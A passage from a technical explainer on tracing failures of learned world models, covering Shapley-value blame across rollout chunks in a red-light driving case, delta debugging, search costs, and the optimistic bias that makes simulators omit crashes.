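The decisive chunk had an average pixel error of 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 255. Errors across the nine chunks ranged from 3.6 to 4.4, and only two chunks had a smaller error than the decisive one. By this measure, OmniDreams was more accurate than usual in that chunk.

The main reason is that the error test restarts from correct images for each prediction. Given a bright red light, OmniDreams predicts a red light 0.27 seconds later. In a free rollout, errors carry over from one prediction to the next. If each prediction kept 80% of the light's redness, the error test would measure a 20% loss every time, but in a free rollout only 26% of the redness would remain after six predictions, or 1.6 seconds.

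The schematic could not have corrected the colour. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* explains that the schematic's traffic lights come from a city map NVIDIA prepared in advance. Such a map can't show a light's colour at a particular moment.

Averaging the error over the whole image also hides mistakes in small objects. OmniDreams produces images of 1,280 by 704 pixels, about 900,000 in all. If the traffic light covers 20 by 20 pixels, turning it from pure red to pure green adds less than 0.1 to the average error. The difference between the best and worst chunks was 0.8, so even a completely wrong light would hardly have moved a chunk up the ranking.

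Replacing just one chunk may have worked partly because of how long the chunks are. Each is exactly as long as OmniDreams's 0.8-second memory, so putting NuRec's images into one probably filled the whole memory with a bright red light. The light then had to start fading again, and the drive ended before the light turned green. With 0.1-second chunks, the memory would still have held mostly faded frames, and replacing one chunk might not have been enough.

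Li and colleagues believe that in learned world models, the error that causes a failure is often small, while the largest errors appear shortly before the failure or after it, when the rollout has already gone wrong. They also saw this pattern in their three other case studies, none of which involved driving.

### One drive, chosen by hand

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper, published in May 2026, tested the method on faults they had inserted into simple games. The red-light case in the November version shows that the method can also work on a fault that arose by itself in a driving simulator. Li and colleagues say they selected all four cases by hand, so this one can't show how often the method would work on such faults.

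The researchers also divided the blame in only one of the ten runs, and they chose the most extreme. In the other nine, the car moved about 3 metres on average with OmniDreams's images, so the premature green light was not unique to the chosen run. But the decisive moment may have come earlier or later in those nine.

Ranking by average pixel error is also an easy method to beat, for the reasons above. A person watching the two videos side by side would probably have noticed within two seconds that one light was red and the other green. The researchers could also have run a simpler experiment, replacing the nine chunks one at a time, and found that the chunk from 1.05 to 1.85 seconds repairs the drive. That takes nine runs, all of which are among the 512 they carried out.

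The full Shapley calculation is more useful when no single replacement works, or when several do and the investigator wants to compare them. In the three-chunk example, replacing either chunk 1 or chunk 2 prevents the failure, and the two chunks have equal Shapley values, so they share the blame equally.

The red-light drive also had more than one repair. The decisive chunk, from 1.05 to 1.85 seconds, ranked seventh of nine by prediction error, so it can't have been among the six that repaired the drive under that ranking. Real images in that chunk were therefore sufficient to keep the car at the line, but not necessary. The chunk is more accurately described as the place where the smallest correction was enough than as the only cause.

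Using NuRec as a stand-in for the real world is less of a problem here than it would be in most drives, because the car stayed close to the recorded path, where reconstructions are most reliable. In a drive with a swerve or a collision, NuRec's errors would affect every comparison with OmniDreams. The method would count any difference between the two as an OmniDreams error, even where OmniDreams was right.

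This case shows a fault in OmniDreams, not in Alpamayo. The method can't find faults in the policy, because the same policy drives in every rollout and only the world around it changes. The shares of the blame still depend on the policy, however. A policy that ignores traffic lights would have driven off in both worlds, so the change of colour would have caused no gap, even though OmniDreams would have made the same mistake.

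### Turning the method on the driving policy

An investigator diagnosing the policy would have to keep the world the same and replace the policy's actions. Three of the four researchers, Li, Lee and Bareinboim, had already divided credit this way in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026). They treat an agent's actions as the players, start from a recorded run, and replace the actions in each coalition with those of a second policy, the baseline. An action's share is its average effect on the result over all the coalitions.

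In one test problem, the agent's first action leads to one of two branches, and the agent then takes many more actions. On the skill branch, its last action determines whether it gets a reward. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward whatever the agent does. The Shapley values correctly give the last action on the luck branch no credit, even when a reward follows. An investigator needs the same distinction to tell whether a car avoided a crash through good driving or because the other vehicle happened to stop.

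The shares depend heavily on the baseline. Li, Lee and Bareinboim show this with a small grid world where an agent takes 13 steps to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. With random actions as the baseline, the steps get nearly equal credit, because every step has to be right. Credit falls only after the door opens, when even a random agent has some chance of reaching the goal.

Their other baseline always takes the shortest path to the goal, ignoring walls. It would have taken the same steps as the agent after the door, so those steps get almost no credit. The credit goes equally to picking up the key, opening the door, and each step in the first room that this baseline would not have taken.

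We can treat the van example the same way by dividing the 1.5 seconds between the van's appearance and the braking into three half-seconds. The result is whether the vehicles collide. We assume that outside the replaced half-seconds, the policy does what it did in the recording.

If the baseline brakes hard from the moment the van appears, replacing the policy's driving in any one of the three half-seconds prevents the collision, so each gets a third of the blame. If the baseline is an attentive driver who begins to brake after 1.0 second, the last half-second gets all the blame and the first two get none, because that driver would also have kept going during them. If the baseline begins to brake after 1.4 seconds, the car hits the van anyway, and no part of the policy's driving gets blame for the collision.

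Each of the three answers is correct for its baseline. The calculation can't determine how good a driver the policy should have been, so an investigator has to choose that standard and state it.

Dividing the blame among half-seconds does not explain why the policy was late. To investigate that, an analyst could treat the outputs of particular modules as the players, with correct outputs as the baseline. In the earlier example with two faults, only correcting both perception and the planner prevented the crash, so each would get half the blame. With two modules and three half-seconds, there would be six players and 64 coalitions. Each additional player doubles the number of coalitions, which is why Li and colleagues also developed a recursive search for long drives.

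The investigator would also need a different kind of accuracy from the world model. In the red-light case, the question was what OmniDreams would do, and running OmniDreams answers that by definition. Judging the policy requires the world model to predict correctly how the van driver and the taxi behind would have responded if the car had acted differently. Any mistake in that prediction will change the policy's share of the blame.

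Hidden facts about the drive also make it harder to divide the blame. Li, Lee and Bareinboim assume that the random influences on a step are independent for different states and actions. Their method keeps the recorded outcome while the rollout matches the record, and draws new random influences once the car acts differently. They point out that any environment can be described this way without changing its probabilities, but two models with the same probabilities can give different counterfactuals, as in the example of the taxi driver's reaction time.

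Suppose again that diesel on the road weakened the car's braking, and that the model's description of the scene leaves out how slippery the road is. If the investigator makes the car brake after 1.0 second, the method samples a new level of grip, most likely that of a dry road, and the car stops short of the van. The investigator then blames the half-second of delay for a crash that earlier braking would not have prevented.

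## Making the search affordable on long drives

The exact calculation for the red light was feasible only because the drive had nine chunks. A drive with T chunks has 2^T coalitions, so a 20-second drive, with 25 chunks of 0.8 seconds, would need about 34 million rollouts, or 21 years of simulated driving. Li and colleagues avoid most of these rollouts by testing long stretches of the drive first and discarding those that make no difference. Programmers have searched for software faults in a similar way for decades.

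### Delta debugging

Delta debugging reduces a failing case to the parts needed to cause the failure. Suppose a file makes a program crash. The algorithm described in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) splits the file in two and runs the program on each half. If one half still causes the crash, the algorithm keeps that half and starts again. If neither does, it splits the file into four and tries each quarter alone and the file with each quarter removed. It moves on to smaller pieces until removing any one remaining piece stops the crash.

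In one of their cases, the Mozilla browser crashed when printing a certain web page, and the algorithm cut the page from 896 lines to one in 57 runs. For n pieces, it needs about log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst, and the number depends heavily on how the pieces are grouped. In another case, one of the 8,721 changes in an update to a program called GDB had introduced a fault. The algorithm needed 470 tests to find it, because most random mixtures of changes did not produce a working program. When Cleve and Zeller kept changes to the same function together, it needed only 97.

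A later version, described in *WDD* (2024), arranges the input as a tree and reduces it level by level, from large units to small ones. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* mentions a related technique that trims a recorded driving scenario to the frames around the events that led to the failure.

Delta debugging could also work on a world-model rollout. In the three-chunk example with the red light, it would find that chunks 1 and 2 together are enough to make the car drive off. It would not say how much each contributed, and if either chunk had been enough alone, it would return only one of them. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, list three assumptions behind such searches:

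- **Monotonicity:** if a set of pieces does not cause the failure, no part of that set does.
- **Unambiguity:** if two sets each cause the failure, the pieces they share also cause it, so there are never two separate causes.
- **Consistency:** every test has a definite result.

Tao and Xue point out that these assumptions can fail in practice. A world model could easily violate the first. Suppose it turns the light green early in a rollout and later adds a pedestrian who keeps the car at the line. The full rollout then shows no failure, even though the first half alone would show one.

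Even a successful search wastes effort. In Tao and Xue's worked example, the algorithm runs 28 tests to reduce an eight-line program to two lines, and 12 of those tests repeat earlier ones.

### Splitting the drive and discarding blocks

The recursive algorithm of Li and colleagues also works from large pieces to small ones, but it calculates a Shapley value for each piece instead of asking only whether the failure survives. It has four steps:

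1. Divide the drive into B blocks of about equal length.
2. Treat each block as a single player, so that all its time steps come from the world model together or not at all, and calculate its share of the transfer gap. With n blocks there are 2^n coalitions. Run all of them if the budget allows, and otherwise a random sample.
3. Divide each block's share by the number of time steps in it. If the size of the result is below a threshold ε, discard the block, which means that later rounds no longer switch it to the world model.
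4. Split each remaining block into B smaller ones and return to step 2, until every block is a single time step.

They illustrate this with a game of Pong, the video tennis game, that lasts about 1,860 steps. The screen goes black 15 times, for one step each, but only the blackouts at steps 536 and 1,311 affect the score. With B = 2, the first round compares the two halves of the game. Each half contains one of the harmful blackouts, so the algorithm keeps both after four rollouts. The second round compares the four quarters using 16 coalitions, and the algorithm discards the first and last quarters. In each later round, it splits the two remaining blocks into four and runs up to 16 rollouts.

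The search narrows to single steps within eleven rounds, so it takes at most 4 + 10 × 16 = 164 rollouts. Li and colleagues needed 156 in their experiment on a game of this length.

They say the cost grows in proportion to 2^K log_B T, where K is the number of steps that cause the gap. The logarithm makes long drives feasible, since doubling the drive's length, T, adds only one round when B is 2. But the factor 2^K understates the number of rollouts. Halving K blocks leaves up to 2K to compare, so a round can take 2^(2K) rollouts, which is 16 for two causes, 1,024 for five and more than a million for ten. The method can therefore handle a very long drive with a few decisive errors much more easily than a short one with many.

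### When it is safe to discard a block

The search works only if a block that contains a decisive error does not look harmless. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the causal steps, with high probability, under three assumptions. First, at most K steps have a share of at least δ, and every other step has a share of exactly zero. Second, errors interact weakly, so a block's share differs from the sum of its steps' shares by at most η. Third, all the causal steps push the result in the same direction.

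The threshold then has to satisfy

α + η < ε < (δ − α − η) · B / T

where α is the error from sampling coalitions instead of running them all. Suppose a single step in a million changes the score by 0.1, B is 2, and both α and η are zero. In the first round, the guilty step shares a block with 499,999 harmless ones, so the block's share per step is only 0.1 / 500,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷. The threshold must lie below that figure, or the algorithm may throw away the culprit with half of the drive. Li and colleagues used 10⁻⁸ for runs of this length.

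The left side of the condition is stricter. In the same example, α + η must also be below 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the interactions between errors can be at most about 1/500,000 of the effect itself. On very long runs, the proof covers only errors whose effects add up almost perfectly, though the algorithm may still work when they don't.

The assumption about direction matters because errors can cancel. Suppose that in the first half of a drive, one error makes the car roll four metres too far and another makes it stop four metres too early. Switching that half to the world model leaves the distance unchanged, so the algorithm discards that half and misses both errors. Li and colleagues expect this to be rare, because a policy trained in a world model has adapted to it, so the model's errors will mostly hurt the policy. Investigators can't rely on this argument if their policy was trained elsewhere.

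They suggest splitting the drive into smaller blocks, or running the search a second time using the absolute value of each difference. The second run would not help in this example, because switching the whole half produces no difference. Smaller blocks would help once they separated the two errors.

Sometimes the error has many causes. If a simulator's brakes are slightly too weak, every moment of braking adds a little to the gap, so the algorithm can discard almost nothing. It then has to sample coalitions of many blocks, which takes nearly as much computation as a method without blocks. Li and colleagues recommend analysing a shorter rollout in such cases, since a constant error shows up quickly. A list of hundreds of moments that contributed equally would be of little use to an investigator anyway. Correcting the brakes throughout the drive would directly test whether they caused the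 gap.

### Tests with planted errors

To check whether the algorithm finds the right steps, Li and colleagues planted errors in three games. They used each unchanged game as the world model and the altered version as the real environment. They compared the recursive algorithm with a flat estimator, SHAP and LIME. The flat estimator calculates the same shares from random coalitions of single steps, without blocks. The researchers adapted SHAP and LIME, which are widely used to explain a model's predictions, to the task. SHAP also uses Shapley values, while LIME fits a simple linear formula.

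In Pong, the planted errors were 10 or 20 blackouts, of which one or two mattered. A method succeeded if removing its top-ranked blackouts restored the normal score. The table gives the average number of rollouts needed to succeed, with a dash where fewer than three of ten attempts succeeded within 5,000 rollouts.

| Length of game | Recursive | Flat | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 28 | 750 | – |
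| 300 steps | 34 | 4,200 | 120 |
| 500 steps | 132 | – | 1,089 |
| 1,000 steps | 148 | – | 1,214 |
| 3,000 steps | 156 | – | – |

SHAP succeeded in two of ten attempts at 100 steps and never in longer games. One reason is that SHAP and LIME replayed the game from fresh random starting points. They therefore measured the average harm from a blackout, an interventional quantity in Pearl's sense, rather than its effect in this game. In the 100-step game, the blackout at step 48 caused the loss of points, but blackouts at steps 52 and 53 would have caused larger losses on average.

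The flat estimator is the fairer comparison, because it estimates the same shares and differs only in how it searches. The scoring slightly favours the recursive algorithm, though, because the researchers used that algorithm's ranking to decide how many blackouts each method could remove.

CoinRun, a game of running and jumping, gave similar results. In one version, collecting a coin subtracted ten points instead of adding ten. In the other, a gust of wind spoiled 70% of the jumps. The recursive algorithm explained the whole gap every time, with 28 to 276 rollouts. With the reversed coins, the flat estimator needed 620 rollouts for games of 100 steps and 3,800 for games of 300, and it failed on longer games. With the wind, it succeeded in two of ten attempts at 1,000 steps. LIME never succeeded in more than three of ten attempts.

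The longest runs come from MiniGrid, where an agent moves around a small room. Li and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from its score at one, two or five randomly chosen steps, and the algorithm found exactly those steps in runs of up to a million steps. With five penalties, it used 3,860 rollouts for runs of 100 steps, 8,148 for about 10,000 steps and 16,916 for a million. The flat estimator needed more than 100,000 rollouts for 500 steps.

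The figure for a million steps is consistent with 2^(2K) per round. It equals 4 + 16 + 256 + 256 + 16 × 1,024, the total for 20 rounds if the last 16 each compare ten blocks.

MiniGrid is also a very easy case for this algorithm. The penalties don't change what the agent does, so each one subtracts 0.1 regardless of the others, and all three assumptions hold exactly. But in a drive, an early error usually changes where the car is when the next error occurs.

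### Repairs on learned world models

Errors that a world model makes by itself provide a harder test because nobody knows their true causes. Li and colleagues therefore again score a ranking by how many replacements it takes to repair the rollout. They did this with DIAMOND, a video model of Pong, and LeWM, which predicts a compressed description of the scene as a robot arm handles a cube. Both models tend to predict better outcomes than the simulator that stands in for reality produces.

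The DIAMOND test covers 14 rollouts of 100 steps, and the LeWM test covers 45 episodes of ten blocks. The researchers ranked moments in four ways: by the size of their Shapley value, by their Shapley value in the direction of the gap, by prediction error in the image, and by prediction error in the model's compressed description. The table gives the average number of replacements needed.

| Ranking | DIAMOND, steps | LeWM, blocks |
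|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, in the direction of the gap | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| Shapley value, by size | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Image error | 6.0 | – |
| Error in the compressed description | 7.3 | 6.4 |

The paper's main results table shows 2.7 for DIAMOND and 5.2 for LeWM, so it uses the more favourable rule for each model. With the other rule, the Shapley ranking beats image error by only 0.6 steps on DIAMOND and does worse than prediction error on LeWM.

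The averages also don't show how much the cases vary. A sign test counts how often one ranking needed fewer replacements than another, ignoring ties, and gives the probability p that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven. Li and colleagues report p for three of the comparisons below, and the other three values can be calculated from their counts.

| Comparison | Shapley needed fewer | Shapley needed more | p |
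|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, direction, against image error | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| DIAMOND, direction, against compressed error | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| DIAMOND, size, against image error | 8 | 4 | 0.39 |
| DIAMOND, size, against compressed error | 11 | 2 | 0.02 |
| LeWM, size, against compressed error | 24 | 12 | 0.065 |
| LeWM, direction, against compressed error | 16 | 25 | 0.21 |

At the usual 0.05 significance level, the Shapley ranking beats only one of the two error measures on DIAMOND and none on LeWM. Li and colleagues think the two ranking rules differ because errors interact, so repairing one moment changes how much the others matter. They recommend trying both. This is sensible, but it gives the Shapley method two chances at a repair, while each prediction-error measure had only one.

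Prediction error also takes far less computation, since it requires only one prediction per step. On DIAMOND, the Shapley calculation took an average of 4,371 rollouts for 100 steps of Pong, compared with 28 for a game of the same length with planted blackouts. The learned model's errors left many more blocks active, so the algorithm could discard much less.

On the cube, the recursion didn't reduce the number of rollouts. Its four rounds took 4, 16, 256 and 1,024 rollouts, 1,300 in all. The last round compared all ten blocks, so it alone took as many rollouts as running every coalition of those blocks from the start.

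The cube episodes don't meet the conditions of the theorem either. In ten episodes that Li and colleagues examined closely, the largest interaction averaged 40.6 units of the planner's score, while the average share of a block was 20.2. Even without sampling error, the pruning condition would require every causal block to have a share above 240. Of the 45 episodes, 18 needed fewer than five blocks to repair when blocks were ranked by size, compared with nine when they were ranked by prediction error. The other 27 needed between five and nine of the ten blocks, which hardly narrows down the cause.

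The individual cases are more encouraging. In one episode, the gripper dropped the cube, but LeWM predicted that it picked the cube up again. The planner's score, which measures the distance from the goal, was 424 in the simulator and 42 in the model. Replacing the block with the largest share raised the model's score to 418.

In a 100-step Pong rollout, DIAMOND simulated the ball passing the opponent at step 66, although the real opponent had returned it. Replacing any one of 13 steps, including step 61, would have restored the real score. The largest image error came at step 70, after the false point, and replacing that step changed nothing. Testing the steps one at a time takes at most 100 rollouts, compared with 3,356 for the Shapley calculation.

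Ranking chunks in the direction of the gap showed its most consistent advantage on a simulated humanoid robot. The researchers took five falls that the robot's world model had missed and divided each 30-second run into 94 chunks. Ranking in the direction of the gap repaired the rollouts with a median of 11 chunks, compared with 17 for ranking by size and 22 for ranking by prediction error.

In the fall they studied most closely, the robot tipped over backwards while getting up from the floor, but the model predicted that it would stand up. Replacing the four chunks with the largest prediction errors, up to 250 millimetres, closed only 3% of the gap. Two earlier chunks with high Shapley values had errors of about 15 millimetres. This supports the idea that a small early error can decide the outcome, but five falls and one world model are too few to show how common that is.

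The analysis of that fall took 16,108 rollouts, or 134 hours of simulated movement. It also let the reference simulator take over from states the original run never reached, which an investigator with only a recording from a real road can't do.

### How much driving has to be simulated

The compute required depends on both the number of rollouts and their length, and each rollout gets longer as the drive does. The table shows the most that the recursive algorithm would need with B = 2 and 0.8-second chunks, if the drive met the algorithm's three assumptions.

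| Drive | Decisive chunks | Rollouts | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2 | 68 | 23 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 5 | 2,324 | 13 hours |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 148 | 25 hours |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 7,444 | 52 days |

The 512 rollouts for the red light added up to about an hour. In the million-step result, each rollout of a million frames lasts more than nine hours at 30 frames per second, so 16,916 of them add up to about 18 years.

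The rollouts in a round can run in parallel on several processors, but the rounds must run one after another. OmniDreams generates 68 frames per second with one camera, so a million-frame rollout takes about four hours. Even with a separate processor for every rollout, 20 rounds would take more than three days, not counting the time to run the driving policy.

No current world model could simulate a nine-hour drive. Li and colleagues estimate that even leading interactive models stay consistent for only a few minutes, or roughly 14,000 steps. So although the MiniGrid result shows that the search can handle a million steps, it doesn't show that anyone can diagnose a drive that long.

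### Making each rollout shorter

The easiest way to shorten the search is to use coarser chunks, since there is no point in dividing blame more finely than the chunks in which OmniDreams generates its frames. An investigator could also stop the recursion once the blocks are a second or two long and watch the remaining footage, though the answer would be less precise.

If two coalitions match on the first five chunks and use the same random draws, their rollouts are identical through those chunks, so the simulator can compute that part once, save its state, and continue each rollout from there. For nine chunks, separate rollouts generate 512 × 9 = 4,608 chunks. Sharing every common beginning reduces this to 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,022, which would cut the hour needed for the red-light example to about 14 minutes. The game simulators that Li and colleagues tested on can save and restore their states.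 For a driving simulation, the saved state would have to include the positions of all road users, the recent frames in the world model's memory, and the driving policy's internal state.

An investigator can also skip the uneventful start of a drive. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, do this with a small wheeled robot that follows a track. In their example, the robot leaves the track at the 17th of 20 recorded positions. The algorithm drops everything after the failure and restarts the simulation from the 9th position. The robot still fails, so the algorithm tries starting from the 13th, which also leads to failure, and then from the 15th, which doesn't. It finally selects the 14th as the starting point.

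This shortcut can mislead if the failure depends on something the restart leaves out. Before the fatal collision with the woman pushing a bicycle, the vehicle kept changing its classification of her, which repeatedly cleared its record of her movement. A replay that began a second before the impact with an empty record would reproduce that fault even in a system that kept the record when classifications changed.

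The search also takes longer when a simulator gives different results on repeated runs, because each test must be repeated. Valle and colleagues ran each shortened test 30 times to see whether it still produced the same type of failure. To save time, they developed a version of their method that accepts a shorter test provisionally, does the repeated runs later, and goes back to an earlier test if the check fails.

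It was clearly faster in two of six elevator scenarios, one of three tracks for the wheeled robot and three of five robot-arm tasks. Restarting from a stable state, such as a quiet moment in the elevator traffic, brought little further benefit, as it was clearly faster in one robot-arm task and clearly slower in one elevator scenario. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which Valle and colleagues attribute to removing parts of the test where chance could change the outcome.

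Li and colleagues avoid repeating rollouts on DIAMOND by using the same random draws in every one. This saves computation, but the resulting division of blame applies to only one set of draws. Repeating the 148 rollouts for the ten-minute drive 30 times each would increase the simulated driving from 25 hours to a month.

A simulator that needs less compute can do some of the searching. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) looked for ways a car could hit a pedestrian at a crossing. They first found collisions in a crude simulation, then started a detailed simulation near the end of a run that had led to a collision and gradually moved the starting point earlier. If several starting points in a row produced no collision, they dismissed the original collision as a product of the crude simulation.

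Koren and colleagues searched for failures in a crude simulator first, then in a detailed one. In three case studies, this took 6% to 44% of the detailed simulation steps that a direct search needed, plus 25,600 to 112,000 crude steps. They were looking for new failures, not explaining a recorded one, but an investigator could use the same order. A simulator of positions could screen a long drive for moments when the traffic behaved wrongly, and the video model could then examine only those moments. The position simulator would miss any error that exists only in the images, such as a red light that fades to green.

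## When the simulator does not reproduce failures

The searches in the last section start from a failure, so they need a world model that shows a crash whenever one would have happened, and many world models don't. Suppose an investigator restarts the van drive from a moment when the van is in view and gives the world model the path the car actually took. The simulated car reaches the spot where the van stood, but the van has faded from the image and the car keeps driving.

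Direct prediction leaves the van out because the shared history contains no sign of it coming, whereas here the van disappears even though it is clearly visible.

### Why dangerous actions look safe

*AD-R1* (Yan, Tang et al., 2025) calls this tendency optimistic bias. A world model with this bias may make a pedestrian vanish when the requested path leads into them, or turn grass into asphalt when the path crosses a lawn. In one example, a world model called DOME deleted the planted strip in the middle of a road when the requested path crossed it.

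They trace the bias to the training data, which come almost entirely from careful drivers. In these recordings, a car often heads towards a pedestrian for a moment, but then the driver brakes or the pedestrian steps clear, and the next frames show open road. The recordings hardly ever show a car continuing into an occupied space.

The model has learned three regularities from driving data: objects stay where they are, the car follows the path it is given, and the space the car moves into is free. When the requested path runs into an obstacle, at most two of these can hold. If the first fails, the obstacle vanishes. If the second fails, the car leaves the requested path, and *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta et al., 2025) shows this happening in Vista when it is commanded to steer off the road. The model simulates a collision only if the third fails, and careful driving provides almost no examples of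 collisions to learn from.

An investigator will notice if the simulation omits the recorded crash, because that crash is in the log. The bias is harder to detect when the world model reproduces the recorded crash but omits a crash that a different action would have caused, because there is no recording of that action to compare with the simulation. Suppose a car hit a van while a cyclist was riding to the right of the car. The investigator asks whether swerving right would have avoided the van, and the world model shows the car passing through an empty lane, when it would really have hit the cyclist.

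Such errors can easily outnumber the changes that really prevent the crash. Suppose an investigator tries ten changes and only two would have prevented it. If the world model turns half of all crashes into safe outcomes, six changes will appear to work, and four of those will be wrong. Investigators can check for this problem by deliberately simulating a collision, for example by steering the car into a parked vehicle in the same scene. If the parked vehicle vanishes, a safe outcome in that scene is not evidence that a change would have prevented the crash.

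### Adding synthetic failures to the training data

Yan and colleagues tried to remove the bias by training a world model on failures as well. Their model divides an 80-by-80-metre area around the car into 40-centimetre cubes. It predicts what each cube will contain over the next three seconds, in half-second steps, rather than generating images.

To make a failure, they take a safe drive from nuScenes and choose a target for the car to hit or enter. The target is a point just off the road, a solid object such as a barrier, or the place another road user will reach if it keeps its present speed. The supplement to *AD-R1* gives the formula for the car's new path:

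p_{t+k} = (1 − γ_k) · p_inertial + γ_k · p_intercept, with γ_k = (k/K)²

Here p_inertial is where the car would be at step k if it kept moving as it was, p_intercept is where it would be if it headed straight for the target, and K is the number of steps. With six steps, the weight γ is 3% after half a second, 25% after one and a half seconds and 100% at the end. The car therefore drifts into the obstacle instead of turning sharply towards it.

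Training the model also requires data on what the scene looks like along the new path. Yan and colleagues shift the recorded contents of the cubes to the car's new position. As in a log replay, other road users don't react, even when the car hits them. A model trained on these clips can learn that a path leads to a collision, but not what the other road user would have done to avoid it. It could therefore also predict a crash that an alert cyclist would have prevented.

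The researchers made 1,800 such clips. In 40% of them the car hits another road user, in 30% it hits a fixed object, and in 30% it leaves the road. During training, they drew one sample in five from these clips and the rest from real drives.

They also changed the network in two ways. One change gives more weight to the parts of the scene along the requested path, so that the model can't easily ignore an obstacle there. The other penalises the model if the ego vehicle strays from the path:

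L_fidelity = Σ_k w_k · ‖p̂_{t+k} − p_{t+k}‖²

Here, p̂ is the predicted position of the ego vehicle, p is the requested position, and w_k is the weight of step k. Without this penalty, the model could lower its error on ordinary drives by learning to avoid hazards, which the policy is supposed to do.

To measure the bias, Yan and colleagues made a benchmark of another 450 clips with unsafe paths. Each score is the volume that the prediction and the reference share, as a percentage of the volume that at least one of them fills.

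| World model | Whole scene | Around the car's path | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 21.0 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| I²-World | 30.9 | 21.4 | 14.2 |
| AD-R1 | 40.2 | 45.9 | 25.1 |

The fairest comparison is with I²-World, because Yan and colleagues based their model on it. Adding the synthetic failures raised the whole-scene score from 30.9 to 37.2, and the changes to the network raised it to 40.2.

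It is hard to tell from the scores how many crashes a model would miss. If it predicts a two-metre-wide car one metre too far to the side, the overlap score is only a third, so a low score can mean that a road user vanished or that it was slightly out of place. The reference clips also come from the same procedure as the synthetic training data, so the benchmark shows that the model learned to apply this procedure to new scenes, but not that it predicts real crashes.

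### What the bias does to a driving policy

Yan and colleagues also used world models to train driving policies, which gives more direct evidence of the harm the bias can do. The policy proposes a group of paths, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and a formula deducts points for collisions and for leaving the road. Training then makes the paths with above-average scores more likely. If the world model fails to predict a collision, the path that would cause it loses no points for it.

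The starting policy, DiffusionDrive, scored 88.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives whose score combines safety, progress and comfort. Training with I²-World as the judge lowered the score to 85.3. Adding synthetic failures to the world model's training data raised it to 89.1. The changes to the network raised it to 89.3, and a more detailed scoring formula raised it to 89.8.

The score of a second policy, ReCogDrive, rose from 86.5 to 91.9. Yan and colleagues list the gain as 1.1 points, which matches the improvement over 90.8, the score of a version that other researchers had already refined by trial and error.

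Safety improved less than one might infer from these totals. According to the supplement, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.6%. Its scores rose by 2.6 points for progress and 1.3 for staying on the drivable surface, but fell by 0.1 for keeping a safe time gap.

More failures in the training data did not always help. When half the samples were synthetic, the overlap around the car's path was about the same as when one in five were, but DiffusionDrive's score after training fell to 87.4, lower than before training. Yan and colleagues attribute the accompanying drop in whole-scene accuracy to the simplified physics of the synthetic clips.

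### Learning about crashes from CARLA

Yang and colleagues take their dangerous examples from the CARLA simulator, where crashes hurt no one. They trained ReSim, a world model that generates video, on about 4 million clips of real driving from the OpenDV collection, 85,000 from NAVSIM and 88,000 simulated clips from CARLA. Some of the CARLA clips show a competent driving program, and others show one that picks its steering and speed at random. The model learns what streets look like from the real footage and what happens after a bad decision from the random driving.

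They withheld the car's path for half of the NAVSIM clips during training, so the model also learned to predict what a driver would normally do. They always supplied the path for CARLA clips, because the steering was random and the model could not have predicted it from the images. They also trained the model more often on very noisy frames, because a network can restore a slightly noisy frame by averaging the neighbouring ones, without learning how anything moves.

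Yang and colleagues tested whether the generated car follows the requested path, using 540 clips from Waymo's public dataset, which ReSim was not trained on. They recovered the car's path from each generated video and compared it with the requested one. The error was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without the CARLA clips and 0.86 for the full model. Real footage gave an error of 0.58, so about that much comes from the measurement itself.

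Those paths came from competent human drivers. For hazardous paths, the researchers asked people to compare videos from different models, and ReSim received the most votes for realism and for following the path. These votes don't measure how often a collision appears when it should.

Another of their tests comes closer to a diagnosis, because it measures whether the system can tell which of two plans would fail in the same scene. It uses 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies fails and the other succeeds. A world model generates a video for each policy's plan, a second network scores the videos, and the car follows the plan with the higher score. Yang and colleagues trained this second network on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults.

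| How the plan was chosen | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Always the first policy | 47.7 |
| Always the second policy | 47.2 |
| Vista | 59.2 |
| Average of the two plans | 66.8 |
| ReSim without CARLA clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Always the better plan | 94.2 |

Choosing at random would score about 47.5, so ReSim achieved 57% of the possible improvement over random choice. Without the dangerous clips from CARLA it achieved 48%, so those clips helped but explain only a small part of its lead over Vista. Vista also used its own scoring method, so the comparison doesn't isolate video quality. Even the full ReSim model fell 20 points short of the best possible score, so it often chose the worse plan.

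### Optimism in games and robots

Li and colleagues found errors in the same direction in all three learned world models they tested outside driving. The clearest case is DIAMOND, the video model of Pong. They ran its policy from 48 starting points, for up to 2,000 steps each, in both the model and the real game.

| Steps | Average excess in predicted score | Runs with a predicted score that was too high |
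|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 points | 16 of 48 |
| 500 | 5.8 points | 47 of 48 |
| 1,000 | 11.9 points | 47 of 48 |
| 2,000 | 23.9 points | 48 of 48 |

DIAMOND never predicted a score that was too low, and its overestimate grew by about 12 points per 1,000 steps. If its errors had been random in direction, some runs would have scored lower in the model than in the game.

A planner using LeWM, a model of a robot arm that handles a cube, failed in 23 of 30 attempts, and LeWM had predicted success in 21 of those 23. For the model of the humanoid robot, the median difference between its predicted score and the simulator's was 0.004 over 1,691 clips, on a scale where 1 is the best possible score. But 28 of the clips contained a fall, and in 23 of those the model predicted that the robot would stay up. These clips overlap and cover only five separate falls, so the rate of 23 in 28 is uncertain. Still,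 the result shows that a small median error can hide a model's failure on the few cases that matter to an investigator.

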